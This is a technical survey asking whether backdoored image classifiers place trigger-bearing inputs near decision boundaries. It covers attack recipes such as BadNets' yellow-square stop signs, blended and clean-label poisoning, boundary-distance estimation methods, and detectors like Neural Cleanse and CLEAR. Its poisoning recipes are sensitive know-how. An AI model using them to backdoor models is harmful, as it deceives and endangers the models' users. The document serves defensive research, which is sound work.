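# Do backdoored models place triggered samples near decision boundaries?

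## Backdoors, decision boundaries and what is being claimed

A backdoor attack on a classifier plants a hidden rule in the model. The backdoored model (also called a Trojan model) gives ordinary inputs their correct labels, so it passes the usual accuracy tests. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a label the attacker chose. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, though they also work on sound and graph data.

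A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. A backdoor changes this division so that inputs with the trigger fall in a different region than they otherwise would. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs land close to the edge of their new region or deep inside it.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard example is the stop sign in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers played a dishonest company that a user pays to train a traffic-sign detector. They started with 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on some of the stop signs and changed the label of those signs from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together, without changing its architecture. Training reduces the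 error on all the examples at once, so the network learned to recognize ordinary signs and also to classify stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs.

The altered training images are called poisoned examples. A triggered sample is an input with the trigger that the model receives after training. The target label is "speed limit". The source label is "stop", which is the correct answer before anyone adds the square.

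On clean images, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence. A user who checks such a model on held-out photographs finds nothing wrong, because none of those photographs has a yellow square.

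An attacker needs only a few poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, and the trained model assigned the target label to more than 90% of triggered samples. An attacker who controls the model itself can edit the weights without poisoning the training data.

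Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change calculated to make a model misclassify them. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that an adversarial change is specific to one image and requires no tampering with the model, whereas a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images because someone trained the model to respond to it. Researchers also use adversarial-example algorithms to estimate how far an input is from a decision boundary.

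A poisoned example and a triggered sample can also be quite different things. Chen and colleagues mix a trigger pattern $k$ into an image $x$ by the formula

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. In one version the pattern is a pair of glasses, and the formula applies only to the pixels that the glasses cover. They used $\alpha = 0.2$ for the training images, so that a human inspector would hardly notice anything, and $\alpha = 1$ at test time, which amounts to simply wearing the glasses. The change to the image is $\alpha(k-x)$, so for a given face the triggered sample lies five times as far from the clean photograph as the poisoned example would.

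Attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned examples. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks "dirty-label" if they change the labels, as in the stop-sign case, and "clean-label" if they leave them correct. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target label. This alone barely worked, because the network could classify those images correctly without the trigger. So they first distorted each image enough to make its usual features hard to learn, and the network relied on the trigger instead. At test time, the attacker puts the same trigger on undistorted images with other labels.

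*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) contains a simple geometric model of the difference between poisoned training examples and triggered test samples. The position of a poisoned example helps determine where the boundary lies. At test time, the trigger shifts all source-label inputs by a fixed step, and those that cross the boundary get the target label. The location of the poisoned examples alone therefore doesn't determine where the triggered samples lie.

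### Kinds of trigger and choices of target

Three kinds of trigger come up again and again in the experiments:

- A visible patch covers a few pixels and leaves the rest alone. The yellow square is one, and for handwritten digits Gu and colleagues needed only a single bright pixel in the corner.
- A blended pattern lies faintly over the whole image, such as the Hello Kitty cartoon that Chen and colleagues mixed into photographs of faces.
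- A near-invisible trigger alters the image in a way that people tend to miss. The attack in *WaNet* (2021) bends the picture slightly with a smooth warp and adds no pattern at all.

The trigger takes other forms in other kinds of data. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) worked with audio clips where the trigger is a short stretch of noise and graphs where it is a small subgraph.

The attacker also chooses the target label for each original label. In a many-to-one attack, the trigger sends inputs of every label to a single target. In a many-to-many attack, each label has its own target. For example, one of Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers classified a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. (They call this "all-to-all"; the "many" terms come from *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020).) This attack worked about as well as the simpler one, with an average error of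 0.56% relative to the attacker's intended labels.

The geometry depends on whether the attack is many-to-one or many-to-many. A many-to-one attack requires a single region to contain triggered samples from every source class. In a many-to-many attack, every region can be a target for one label and a source for another, so the target region depends on the source label.

### Regions and boundaries

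A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. For each point $x$, a classifier computes one score per label, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and outputs the label with the highest score. The decision region of a label is the set of points where that label has the highest score.

The decision boundary is where the highest score is a tie. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines it as the set of inputs for which at least two labels share the maximum score. For a target label $t$ and some other label $k$, the stretch of boundary between them is

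$$\mathcal{B}_{t,k} = \{x : f_t(x) = f_k(x) \ge f_j(x) \text{ for every other label } j\}.$$

The condition on the other labels $j$ rules out ties between labels that score below the top one. Suppose a photograph scores 0.3 for "stop", 0.3 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "warning". Although "stop" and "speed limit" are tied, the photograph lies in the interior of the warning region, and a small change to it would not produce either label.

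If each score is a linear function, $f_k(x) = w_k^\top x + b_k$, then the points where $f_t = f_k$ form a flat surface perpendicular to $w_t - w_k$. In a deep network the surface bends, and it can be close to an input in one direction but far from it in nearly all others.

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that gives it any different label. Its distance to the target region is the length of the smallest change that gives it the target label. For a clean stop sign, the distance to the target region is at least as large as the boundary distance, and often much larger. A successful triggered sample is already in the target region, so only its boundary distance is of interest. Both lengths depend on the norm, the rule for adding up changes across pixels, so a patch that changes a few pixels by a lot can be small under one norm and large under another.

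### Three different claims

People who say that a backdoored model "puts things near the boundary" may have any of three claims in mind.

Claim A is that triggered samples lie near the edge of the target region, measured from the sample outward to the decision boundary. If the claim is right, a small change to a triggered sample is enough to undo the attack.

Claim B is that clean inputs lie near the target region in a backdoored model. Here the distance is measured from an ordinary image without a trigger.

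Claim C is that the target label's boundary is tangent to the boundaries of other labels. For this to be true, the surfaces would have to meet at a point and share a tangent plane there.

Claims A and B both need a baseline for "near". For claim A, the natural baseline is the boundary distances of clean inputs in the same model. For claim B, it is either a clean model or the distances to the other labels in the same model.

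Wang and colleagues give a short argument for claim B. If adding the trigger to a stop sign makes the model classify it as a speed-limit sign, then the smallest change that moves the stop sign into the target region can be no larger than the trigger. Attackers prefer small triggers to avoid notice, so the target region should be close to every clean input on which the trigger works. The assumption that triggers are small is weaker for a pattern that covers the whole image. The argument also doesn't establish how far past the boundary the trigger moves the input, which claim A depends on.

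Wang and colleagues illustrate their idea with labels in a row and one extra "trigger dimension". Adding invented numbers to this picture shows how claim B differs from claim A. Suppose speed-limit signs occupy 0 to 4 on a line, warning signs 4 to 8, and stop signs 8 to 12, with typical clean signs at the midpoints, 2, 6 and 10. In a clean model, a typical stop sign must move 6 units, across the whole warning region, to be classified as a speed-limit sign.

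We can add a vertical axis for the strength of the yellow square. Clean signs have height 0, and triggered samples have height 4. In this example, the backdoored model outputs "speed limit" for everything at height 1 or more. The clean stop sign is then 1 unit from the target region instead of 6, so claim B holds. Claim A fails because the triggered stop sign is 3 units from the boundary, farther than any typical clean sign, which is at most 2 units from one.

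The outcome depends on the height at which the model learned to switch. If it switches at height 3.5, the triggered sample is only half a unit inside the target region, and claim A is true. Claim B still holds for the stop sign, but more weakly, at 3.5 units instead of 6. The poisoning recipe doesn't dictate either height, so answering the question requires measurement.

A clean input's distance to the target region and its triggered version's distance to the boundary cannot add up to more than the length of the trigger's change, in any norm. This is because the straight line from the clean input to the triggered version has a last point where it enters the target region. The part before that point is at least as long as the first distance, and the part after it is at least as long as the second. A very faint trigger therefore forces both distances to be small in absolute terms, but the triggered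 sample may still be farther from the boundary than clean inputs are.

None of this settles claim C. The speed-limit and stop regions do not touch in the clean picture, but they share a border at the switching height in the backdoored one. A backdoor that works on many labels makes such contact likely between the target region and many others. But tangency depends on the surfaces' directions where they meet, which no list of distances determines.

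### Why the difference matters to a defender

Rajabi and colleagues built a filter that screens inputs as they arrive by estimating each one's distance from the decision boundary. They set a threshold using a small number of clean inputs and discard any input that lies too far from the boundary. A defender who believed claim A would instead discard inputs that lie too close.

In the picture with the switch at height 1, a filter that rejects every distance above 2.5 catches the triggered samples and passes the typical clean signs. A filter that rejects distances below 0.75 catches nothing. With the switch at 3.5, the results are reversed. With real data, the wrong filter would let the attacker's inputs through and also reject some clean images that are ambiguous and lie close to a boundary.

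A defender can make the same mistake when cleaning a training set. *Burn* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies suspected poisoned examples by their unusual distances from the decision boundary and relabels them. If a procedure like this looked for distances that were unusual in the wrong direction, it would relabel good examples and keep the poisoned ones.

Claim B supports a different kind of defence, which inspects the model before anyone uses it and needs no triggered samples. For each label, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean images of all the other labels. A label that needs an abnormally small pattern is probably a target. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes flat slices through the input space, each passing through three clean images, and examines how much of the slice belongs to each label. Such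 a model scanner can work whether claim A is true or false, so a defender could not infer from its success which way to set an input filter.

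## How the distance to a decision boundary is measured

Nobody can compute the exact distance from an input to a large neural network's decision boundary, so the figures in this debate are estimates or bounds. Researchers search for a small change that alters the label, add random noise and count how often the label stays the same, or map a flat slice of the input space. A search or a map can only overstate the distance. The noise method gives a guaranteed minimum distance, but it applies to a modified version of the classifier.

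### Linear classifiers

If every score is linear, there is an exact formula. Suppose a classifier gives input $x$ the label $j$, and $k$ is some other label. Moving straight towards the surface where the two scores tie closes the gap between them at a rate of $\|w_k - w_j\|$ per unit of distance. The distance to that surface is therefore

$$d_k(x) = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_j(x)|}{\|w_k - w_j\|_2}.$$

The boundary distance is the smallest of these values over all the other labels. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the decision region as a polyhedron containing $x$, so the smallest change that alters the label is perpendicular to the nearest face.

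An image with only two pixels is enough to see this at work. Let the labels be A, B and the target T, with scores

$$f_A = -x_1, \qquad f_B = x_1, \qquad f_T = 2x_2 - 3.$$

At the clean point $(-1, 0)$, the scores for A, B and T are 1, −1 and −3, so the label is A. The distance to B is $2/2 = 1$, and the distance to T is $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.79$. The nearest tie between A and T is at $(-0.2, 1.6)$, where both score 0.2 and B scores −0.2. Since A and T tie for the highest score there, the point is on the edge of the target region.

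The trigger adds 4 to the second pixel. At $(-1, 4)$ the scores are 1, −1 and 5, so the label is T. The triggered sample is 1.79 from A's region and 2.68 from B's, so the nearest other label is A, its source label. Its boundary distance is therefore 1.79, which is larger than the clean point's distance of 1, so claim A fails in this example. Claim A would be true for a weaker trigger that added only 2.1, because the point $(-1, 2.1)$ is also in the target region but only 0.09 from the edge.

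### Searching for the smallest change

A deep network has no fixed weight vectors, but near any given input its scores are roughly linear, and their gradients take the place of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm, DeepFool, uses this approximation again and again:

1. Compute every label's score and its gradient at the current point.
2. For each other label $k$, estimate the distance to the tie as $|f_k - f_j| / \|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_j\|_2$, and pick the label with the smallest value.
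3. Move that far in the direction $\nabla f_k - \nabla f_j$.
4. If the label is still $j$, start again from the new point. Otherwise stop, and take the length of the total change as the estimate.

The algorithm often ends exactly on the boundary, so the researchers lengthen the final change by 2% to cross it. On the two-pixel classifier, the algorithm needs one step and gives the exact answer. Su and colleagues use a version of it in *Burn*, with an extra factor that scales each step.

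Any change to an input that alters its label gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If a search finds such a change of length 0.8, a change of length 0.3 in a direction it never tried may also alter the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest change, though they believe it comes close in practice.

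The bound can be very loose. "DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" reports average distances as a fraction of the image vector's length. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, DeepFool gave 0.20 and an older, slower optimization method gave 0.25. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step using only the signs of the gradient, gave 1.0. For GoogLeNet, a much larger photograph classifier, DeepFool gave 0.0019 and the fast gradient sign method gave 0.047, about 25 times as much. Each comparison used the same network and images, so the difference comes entirely from the search method.

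Rajabi and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version of it when they have access to the network's gradients, and an attack called HopSkipJump when they can see only its outputs. All three give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. This matters for claim A, which compares clean and triggered inputs. A search that overestimates both distances equally still ranks the two groups correctly. But if the gradients are a poorer guide around triggered samples, the search takes a longer route to the boundary there and overestimates those distances more.

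The distance also depends on the norm. Most of these studies use the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line length. In this norm, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). If we instead measure a change by its largest effect on any single pixel, the denominator in the formula becomes the sum of the absolute entries of $w_k - w_j$. The clean point in the example is then still 1 from B, but only 1.33 from T.

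### The certified radius from Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues' method starts by replacing the classifier $f$ with a noise-averaged one, $g$. To classify $x$, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, many times over, and outputs the label that $f$ returns most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

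Suppose we know that the top label comes up with probability at least $\underline{p}$, where $\underline{p}$ is above one half. Then $g$ keeps that label everywhere within the certified radius

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

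The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with $\underline{p}$. If we move the input by some $\delta$, its noisy copies move with it, and the top label loses the most probability if all the other labels lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. That boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ from $x$ for the top label to have probability $\underline{p}$ there. Until the moved input reaches the boundary, more than half of its noisy copies are still on the near side, so the label of $g$ doesn't change. Any other arrangement of the regions leaves the top label with at least as much probability.

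$R$ is thus a lower bound on the distance from $x$ to the boundary of $g$. It equals the true distance if $f$ is linear with two labels and we know the probability exactly. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses the probability of the runner-up label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that the simpler formula assumes the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, which can only make the radius smaller.

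The guarantee doesn't apply to $f$, the network that the attacker backdoored. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and $f$ outputs A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it outputs B. The input 0 is then 0.10 from the boundary of $f$. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise moves it into that interval only about 0.4% of the time, so the certified radius is about 2.65. Rajabi and colleagues describe the certified radius as the radius of the largest ball in which the network keeps its label, but the radius of that ball is the exact distance to the boundary of $f$. They also approximate the certified radius with a faster heuristic, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to their values.

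The method has a ceiling as well, because researchers estimate $\underline{p}$ from a finite number of noise draws. If the top label has true probability $p$, then $n$ draws all return it with probability $p^n$. So even when every draw agrees, 99.9% confidence rules out only those values of $p$ for which $p^n$ is below 0.001. The largest radius anyone can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big).$$

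The ceiling on the radius is $1.50\sigma$ for 100 draws, $2.46\sigma$ for 1,000, $3.20\sigma$ for 10,000 and $3.81\sigma$ for 100,000. Two inputs that reach the ceiling get the same radius, even if one is ten times as far from the boundary. This may have affected Rajabi and colleagues' results, since seven combinations of dataset and trigger have the same average radius of 0.893, with almost no spread.

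A larger $\sigma$ raises the ceiling on the radius but makes the images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet photographs, the noise-averaged classifier was 67% accurate at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. If noise pushes the top label's probability below one half, the simple formula gives no positive radius, even when the input is far from the boundary of $f$. This can easily happen with a network that wasn't trained on noisy images.

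### Two-dimensional maps

Su and colleagues draw the slices in *Model X-ray* with a method that earlier researchers developed for ordinary networks. If the three clean images are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the first axis runs along $x_2 - x_1$. The second runs along $x_3 - x_1$ minus its component along the first axis. They lay a square grid over the plane, convert each grid point back into an image and colour the point by the label the model assigns to that image. This requires no gradients or scores. A scaling factor controls how far the grid extends. The earlier researchers set it to 1, while Su and colleagues set it to 5, so their maps show much more of the area around the three images.

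Distances within the plane match distances in the input space, because the map is an undistorted slice of that space. But a point of another colour may lie closer outside the plane than any within it. The two-pixel example shows this with a line in place of a plane. The vertical line through the clean point $(-1, 0)$ and its triggered version enters the target region at height 2. Someone who saw only this line would measure the boundary distance as 2 instead of 1 and would miss label B.

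Measuring within a randomly chosen plane through an image overstates the distance to the boundary, and the error grows with the number of pixels. If a flat boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image with $n$ pixel values, the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary has a projection of length about $\sqrt{2/n}$ onto the plane, so the boundary appears at a distance of about $d\sqrt{n/2}$ within it. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with ten labels, has 3,072 values per image, so the boundary would appear at about 39 times its true distance.

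Planes through three photographs, like those of Su and colleagues, may be even worse than random planes for finding the nearest boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, identified 200 directions in which changes most easily alter a network's labels on CIFAR-10. They then measured how much of the length of different kinds of change lay within the space of those directions. For one network, the fraction was 0.64 for adversarial changes, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Su and colleagues' planes consist entirely of differences between images, so their maps are a poor way to find the nearest boundary, though they can show how much of the surrounding space a label occupies.

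### Score gaps and hidden layers

Some studies use quantities that are easier to compute than boundary distance, such as the score gap or distance in a hidden layer. The score gap is the difference between the two highest scores. A hidden layer represents an input as a list of intermediate values, which the network computes before the scores. Ranking inputs by either quantity may give a different order than ranking them by boundary distance.

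We can see this by adding a clean point at $(-1.9, 0)$ to the two-pixel example and giving the classifier a hidden layer that multiplies the second pixel by 10. The last layer corrects for the scaling, so all the scores stay the same.

| Point | Label | Score gap | Distance in the input | Distance in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, $(-1, 4)$ | T | 4.0 | 1.79 | 3.92 |
| Clean, $(-1.9, 0)$ | A | 3.8 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

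The triggered sample has the larger score gap but the smaller boundary distance. The distance is the gap divided by how fast the gap changes per unit of distance, and the gap between T and A changes faster than the gap between A and B. In a deep network the gradients also vary from input to input, so a gap of 4 can correspond to different distances even for two inputs with the same label.

In the hidden layer, the triggered sample is about twice as far from the boundary as the clean one. If the layer divided the second pixel by 10 instead, the triggered sample would be 0.20 from the boundary and the clean one 0.24, but the classifier would still give every image the same scores. Distances in a hidden layer therefore depend on how the network happens to scale its internal values. A short step in the hidden layer may also lead to a combination of values that no small change to the image can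 produce.

Plots of hidden layers also have to be read carefully. Rajabi and colleagues used t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional points on a page, to plot the last hidden layer's values for clean images of the target label and for triggered samples. The two groups mostly form separate clusters, which shows that the network represents them differently, but both clusters could be close to a decision boundary or both could be far from one.

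### How near ordinary images are

The most detailed measurements for clean images come from networks without backdoors. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compares normally and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in the training data to make a network harder to fool.

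The experiment used 100 test images, ten for each label, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimizer searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted label. It then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until it had 50 directions. The table gives the accuracy of a normally trained and an adversarially trained network after changes of increasing length along the first and the tenth of these directions.

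| Length of change ($\ell_2$) | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A change of length 0.5 is equivalent to changing one colour value by half its range. In the normally trained network, all 100 images had a boundary within that distance in at least ten perpendicular directions. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on images of this size typically has a length of about 14, so the boundary must be much farther away in most random directions. A triggered sample 0.5 from the boundary would still be farther from it than any of these clean images.

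In these experiments, the training method affected distances much more than the architecture did. A change of length 0.5 along the first direction fooled the normal network every time but left the adversarially trained one at 65.4%. The baseline for claim A therefore has to come from the same model.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within the space that the optimizer's directions span, and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distances grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions to this space. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated pockets. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which may make the boundary look nearer than it is. In the normal network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions gave such a point. On handwritten digits, the boundaries were much farther away, and for more than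 95% of the images the optimizer found fewer than 30 directions.

### Curvature

The gradient method treats the boundary as locally flat, so its accuracy depends on how much the boundary bends. Fawzi and colleagues studied two older networks and computed the curvature at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few. More of the curved directions had negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from the image, than positive curvature.

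Paiton and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on 50 images, with ten boundary points each. They used networks with smooth activation functions because curvature requires second derivatives. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, and in normally trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, in line with the earlier result. The boundary was more curved in the directions their optimizer had found than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter.

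Paiton and colleagues also argue that some earlier curvature formulas are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius $r$, whose curvature is $1/r$ in every direction. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis had an average error of about 150, and one by Poole and colleagues had an error of 0.1. The second error would hardly matter with 3,072 dimensions, because in every test it equals $1/(nr)$ for an $n$-dimensional sphere, which is what you get from $n-1$ correct curvatures and one surplus zero. The first error is a concern because Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed the right values in their own setting, and their own measurements support the bias towards negative curvature.

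Like a backdoor trigger, a curved direction can move most images to a single label. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) moved images along the most positively curved directions and recorded the scores. Adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made one network classify it as a frog, and the same pattern had this effect on most other images. Moving along flat directions barely affected the label. Jetley and colleagues also found that the networks rely on the curved directions to classify images correctly, so suppressing these directions reduces accuracy. An untampered network can therefore contain a short route from most images to a single label, so finding one doesn't prove that the network has a backdoor.

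## The case that triggered samples lie near the boundary

Few researchers say outright that triggered samples lie near the boundary (claim A). The best general argument for it is that attackers prefer small triggers, and a small change cannot move an input far past a boundary. A few attacks also place inputs near a boundary on purpose. Most of the published evidence comes from clean images, so it is direct evidence about whether clean inputs lie close to the target region (claim B), but only indirect evidence about where triggered samples lie.

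### The trigger-length bound

Let $d(x)$ be the boundary distance of an input $x$, and let $t$ be the change that the trigger makes to it. If the model doesn't give $x$ the target label but does give it to $x+t$, then

$$d(x) + d(x+t) \le \|t\|.$$

The line from $x$ to $x+t$ crosses the boundary where it last enters the target region. That point is at least $d(x)$ from $x$ and at least $d(x+t)$ from $x+t$.

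This holds for every classifier and every norm. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A patch of $n$ pixels changes $3n$ of them by at most 1 each, so the change has $\ell_2$ length at most $\sqrt{3n}$.

| Trigger | Values changed | Greatest possible length |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 3 | 1.73 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| 3 by 3 patch | 27 | 5.20 |
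| 4 by 4 patch | 48 | 6.93 |
| Pattern blended in at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 3,072 | 11.1 |

These distances are short compared with Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, which has a length of about 14 on an image of this size. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger in a model for ImageNet photographs, which are much larger. The limit of 1.73 applies there too, because it doesn't depend on the size of the image.

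Claim A, however, compares triggered samples with clean inputs. In Paiton and colleagues' normally trained network, every clean input was within 0.5 of a boundary. A trigger that changes every value by 8/255 could put an image 1.2 from the boundary without violating the bound, and that is more than twice as far as any of those clean inputs.

The bound guarantees that a triggered sample is at least as near the boundary as its clean version only if $\|t\| \le 2d(x)$. When $d(x)$ is 0.5, for example, the trigger can be no longer than 1. The condition is easier to meet in adversarially trained networks. In one such network tested by Paiton and colleagues, 36% of images kept the correct label after a change of length 1 along the most vulnerable direction. If these images really are more than 1 from the boundary, a trigger of length 1.74 would leave their triggered versions less than 0.74 from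 it. But those networks had no backdoor, and planting one could move the boundary closer to the clean images too.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, point out an apparent contradiction. An attacker wants a trigger that survives compression and resizing, so a triggered sample should keep the target label after any small change. A clean image should likewise keep its own label. Yet adding or removing a small trigger is also a small change, and either one changes the label.

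They answer by requiring only that most small changes do not change the label. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the trigger can be one of the rare exceptions. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.5 away from a triggered sample. A random change of length 5.2 typically moves the image only about 0.09 towards or away from the boundary, and crosses it less than once in ten million tries. A triggered sample can therefore be very close to the boundary and still keep its label under noise much larger than that distance. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) reports steady output under noise around triggered samples, but this alone does not refute claim A.

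### Attacks that aim for the boundary

The closest thing to an outright statement that triggered samples lie near the decision boundary comes from an attack designed to put them there. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) tracks samples through training and finds that the sparse margin between clusters of different classes is much easier to reshape than the dense interiors. The attack therefore trains a faint trigger that moves an image's features into the margin where several classes meet, and relabels a few such images. This puts the triggered features between clusters, but they may not be near the final decision boundary. The paper also argues that relabelling a few margin points makes the target region expand exponentially, so the triggered samples could be well inside it by the end of training.

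*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that depends on a nearby boundary. The attacker picks one input and adjusts the model's weights until the two highest scores for that input almost tie, with the original label still on top. The attacker then amplifies the tiny numerical differences between two hardware devices, so that the input gets one label on the first device and another on the second. This input does lie near the boundary, but the trigger is the device and the input never changes, whereas an ordinary patch attack adds a patch to the input and does not need a near tie.

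Faint triggers are a more typical case. *NCCR* (2025) argues that a small change disrupts a pattern blended in at low weight, so the triggered sample is less robust than a clean one. It adds that samples with a BadNets patch can be very far from the boundary, because the model has high confidence in the trigger. On this view, claim A holds for only some attacks. The bound is consistent with that, since it restricts a faint trigger more than a conspicuous one if the faint trigger is also short. But the table shows that a pattern covering the whole image at $\alpha = 0.2$ can be longer than a small opaque patch.

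*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) explains why claim A does not follow from the fact that adversarial examples lie very close to the boundary. An adversarial-example algorithm looks for the shortest change that takes a particular input across an existing boundary, so it stops just past it. A trigger moves every input by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and training adjusts the boundary to the trigger, so triggered inputs need not end up just past it.

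Attacks that choose their poisoned examples near the boundary, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, are not evidence for claim A either.

### Pockets around single images

Some backdoors have no trigger. In a sample-targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one image, or a few photographs of one object, and otherwise behave normally. The simplest method is to add a mislabeled image to the training data, such as a photograph of a car labeled "cat". Zhu, Ning and colleagues argue in *CLEAR* that such an image stays among the other cars in the network's feature space, so the decision boundary has to bend around it and form a small "pocket" of the wrong label.

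They illustrate this by training a five-layer network on the Swiss roll, a toy dataset whose points form a spiral. The clean network's boundary is smooth, while the backdoored network's has a small bulge around the mislabelled point.

In image models, they look for pockets with the following search:

1. For a pair of labels, say "car" and "cat", take the 50 validation images that the model most confidently classifies as cars, and record their features in a late layer.
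2. Pick five of these feature vectors at random as anchors, and compute their average.
3. Move the anchors by gradient descent until the model still classifies each one as a car but classifies their average as a cat. A penalty keeps the anchors close to the average.
4. Repeat with new anchors, and flag the model if more than half of the searches succeed.

Zhu and colleagues tested the search on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars from many angles. It detected 93.8% to 100% of backdoored models when the attacker had retrained only the last layer, and 87.1% to 95.7% when the attacker had retrained every layer. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors found none of these backdoors. These rates were measured only on backdoored models, so they don't show that pockets are rare in clean ones.

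This is better evidence for nearness than clean images alone, because it concerns the attacker's own input. If a correctly labelled car lies at feature distance $r$ from the misclassified car, the line between them crosses the boundary, so the boundary is within $r$ in that feature space. In an example that Zhu and colleagues plotted, the pocket point they found was closer to the targeted image than any nearby clean image of the same class. But the targeted image is an ordinary photograph in the middle of its own class. A trigger adds something that clean images lack, and can move an input to a part of the space with no correctly labelled neighbours, where the boundary need not be close. Zhu and colleagues note that even a targeted image's features may move out of their original cluster when the attacker retrains every layer.

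Their repair experiments also suggest that the model mislabels some targeted images more confidently than others. Fine-tuning the last layer on clean images, without any pocket samples, left 45% of the label-flipping backdoors working if the attacker had retrained only that layer, and all of them if the attacker had retrained the whole network. For an attack that distorts correctly labelled images to resemble the targeted one, the figures were 5% and 20%. Zhu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning usually corrects an image whose target-class score is only slightly above its source-class score, but often fails if the model is confident in the wrong label.

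### Clean inputs close to the target label

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, write that inserting a backdoor creates regions of the target label close to other classes. They are describing how far a clean sample must move to change class, although the wording resembles claim A. They expect the smallest change that moves the samples of one class into another to be smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one. They support this with a sketch of the two boundaries and the performance of a detector.

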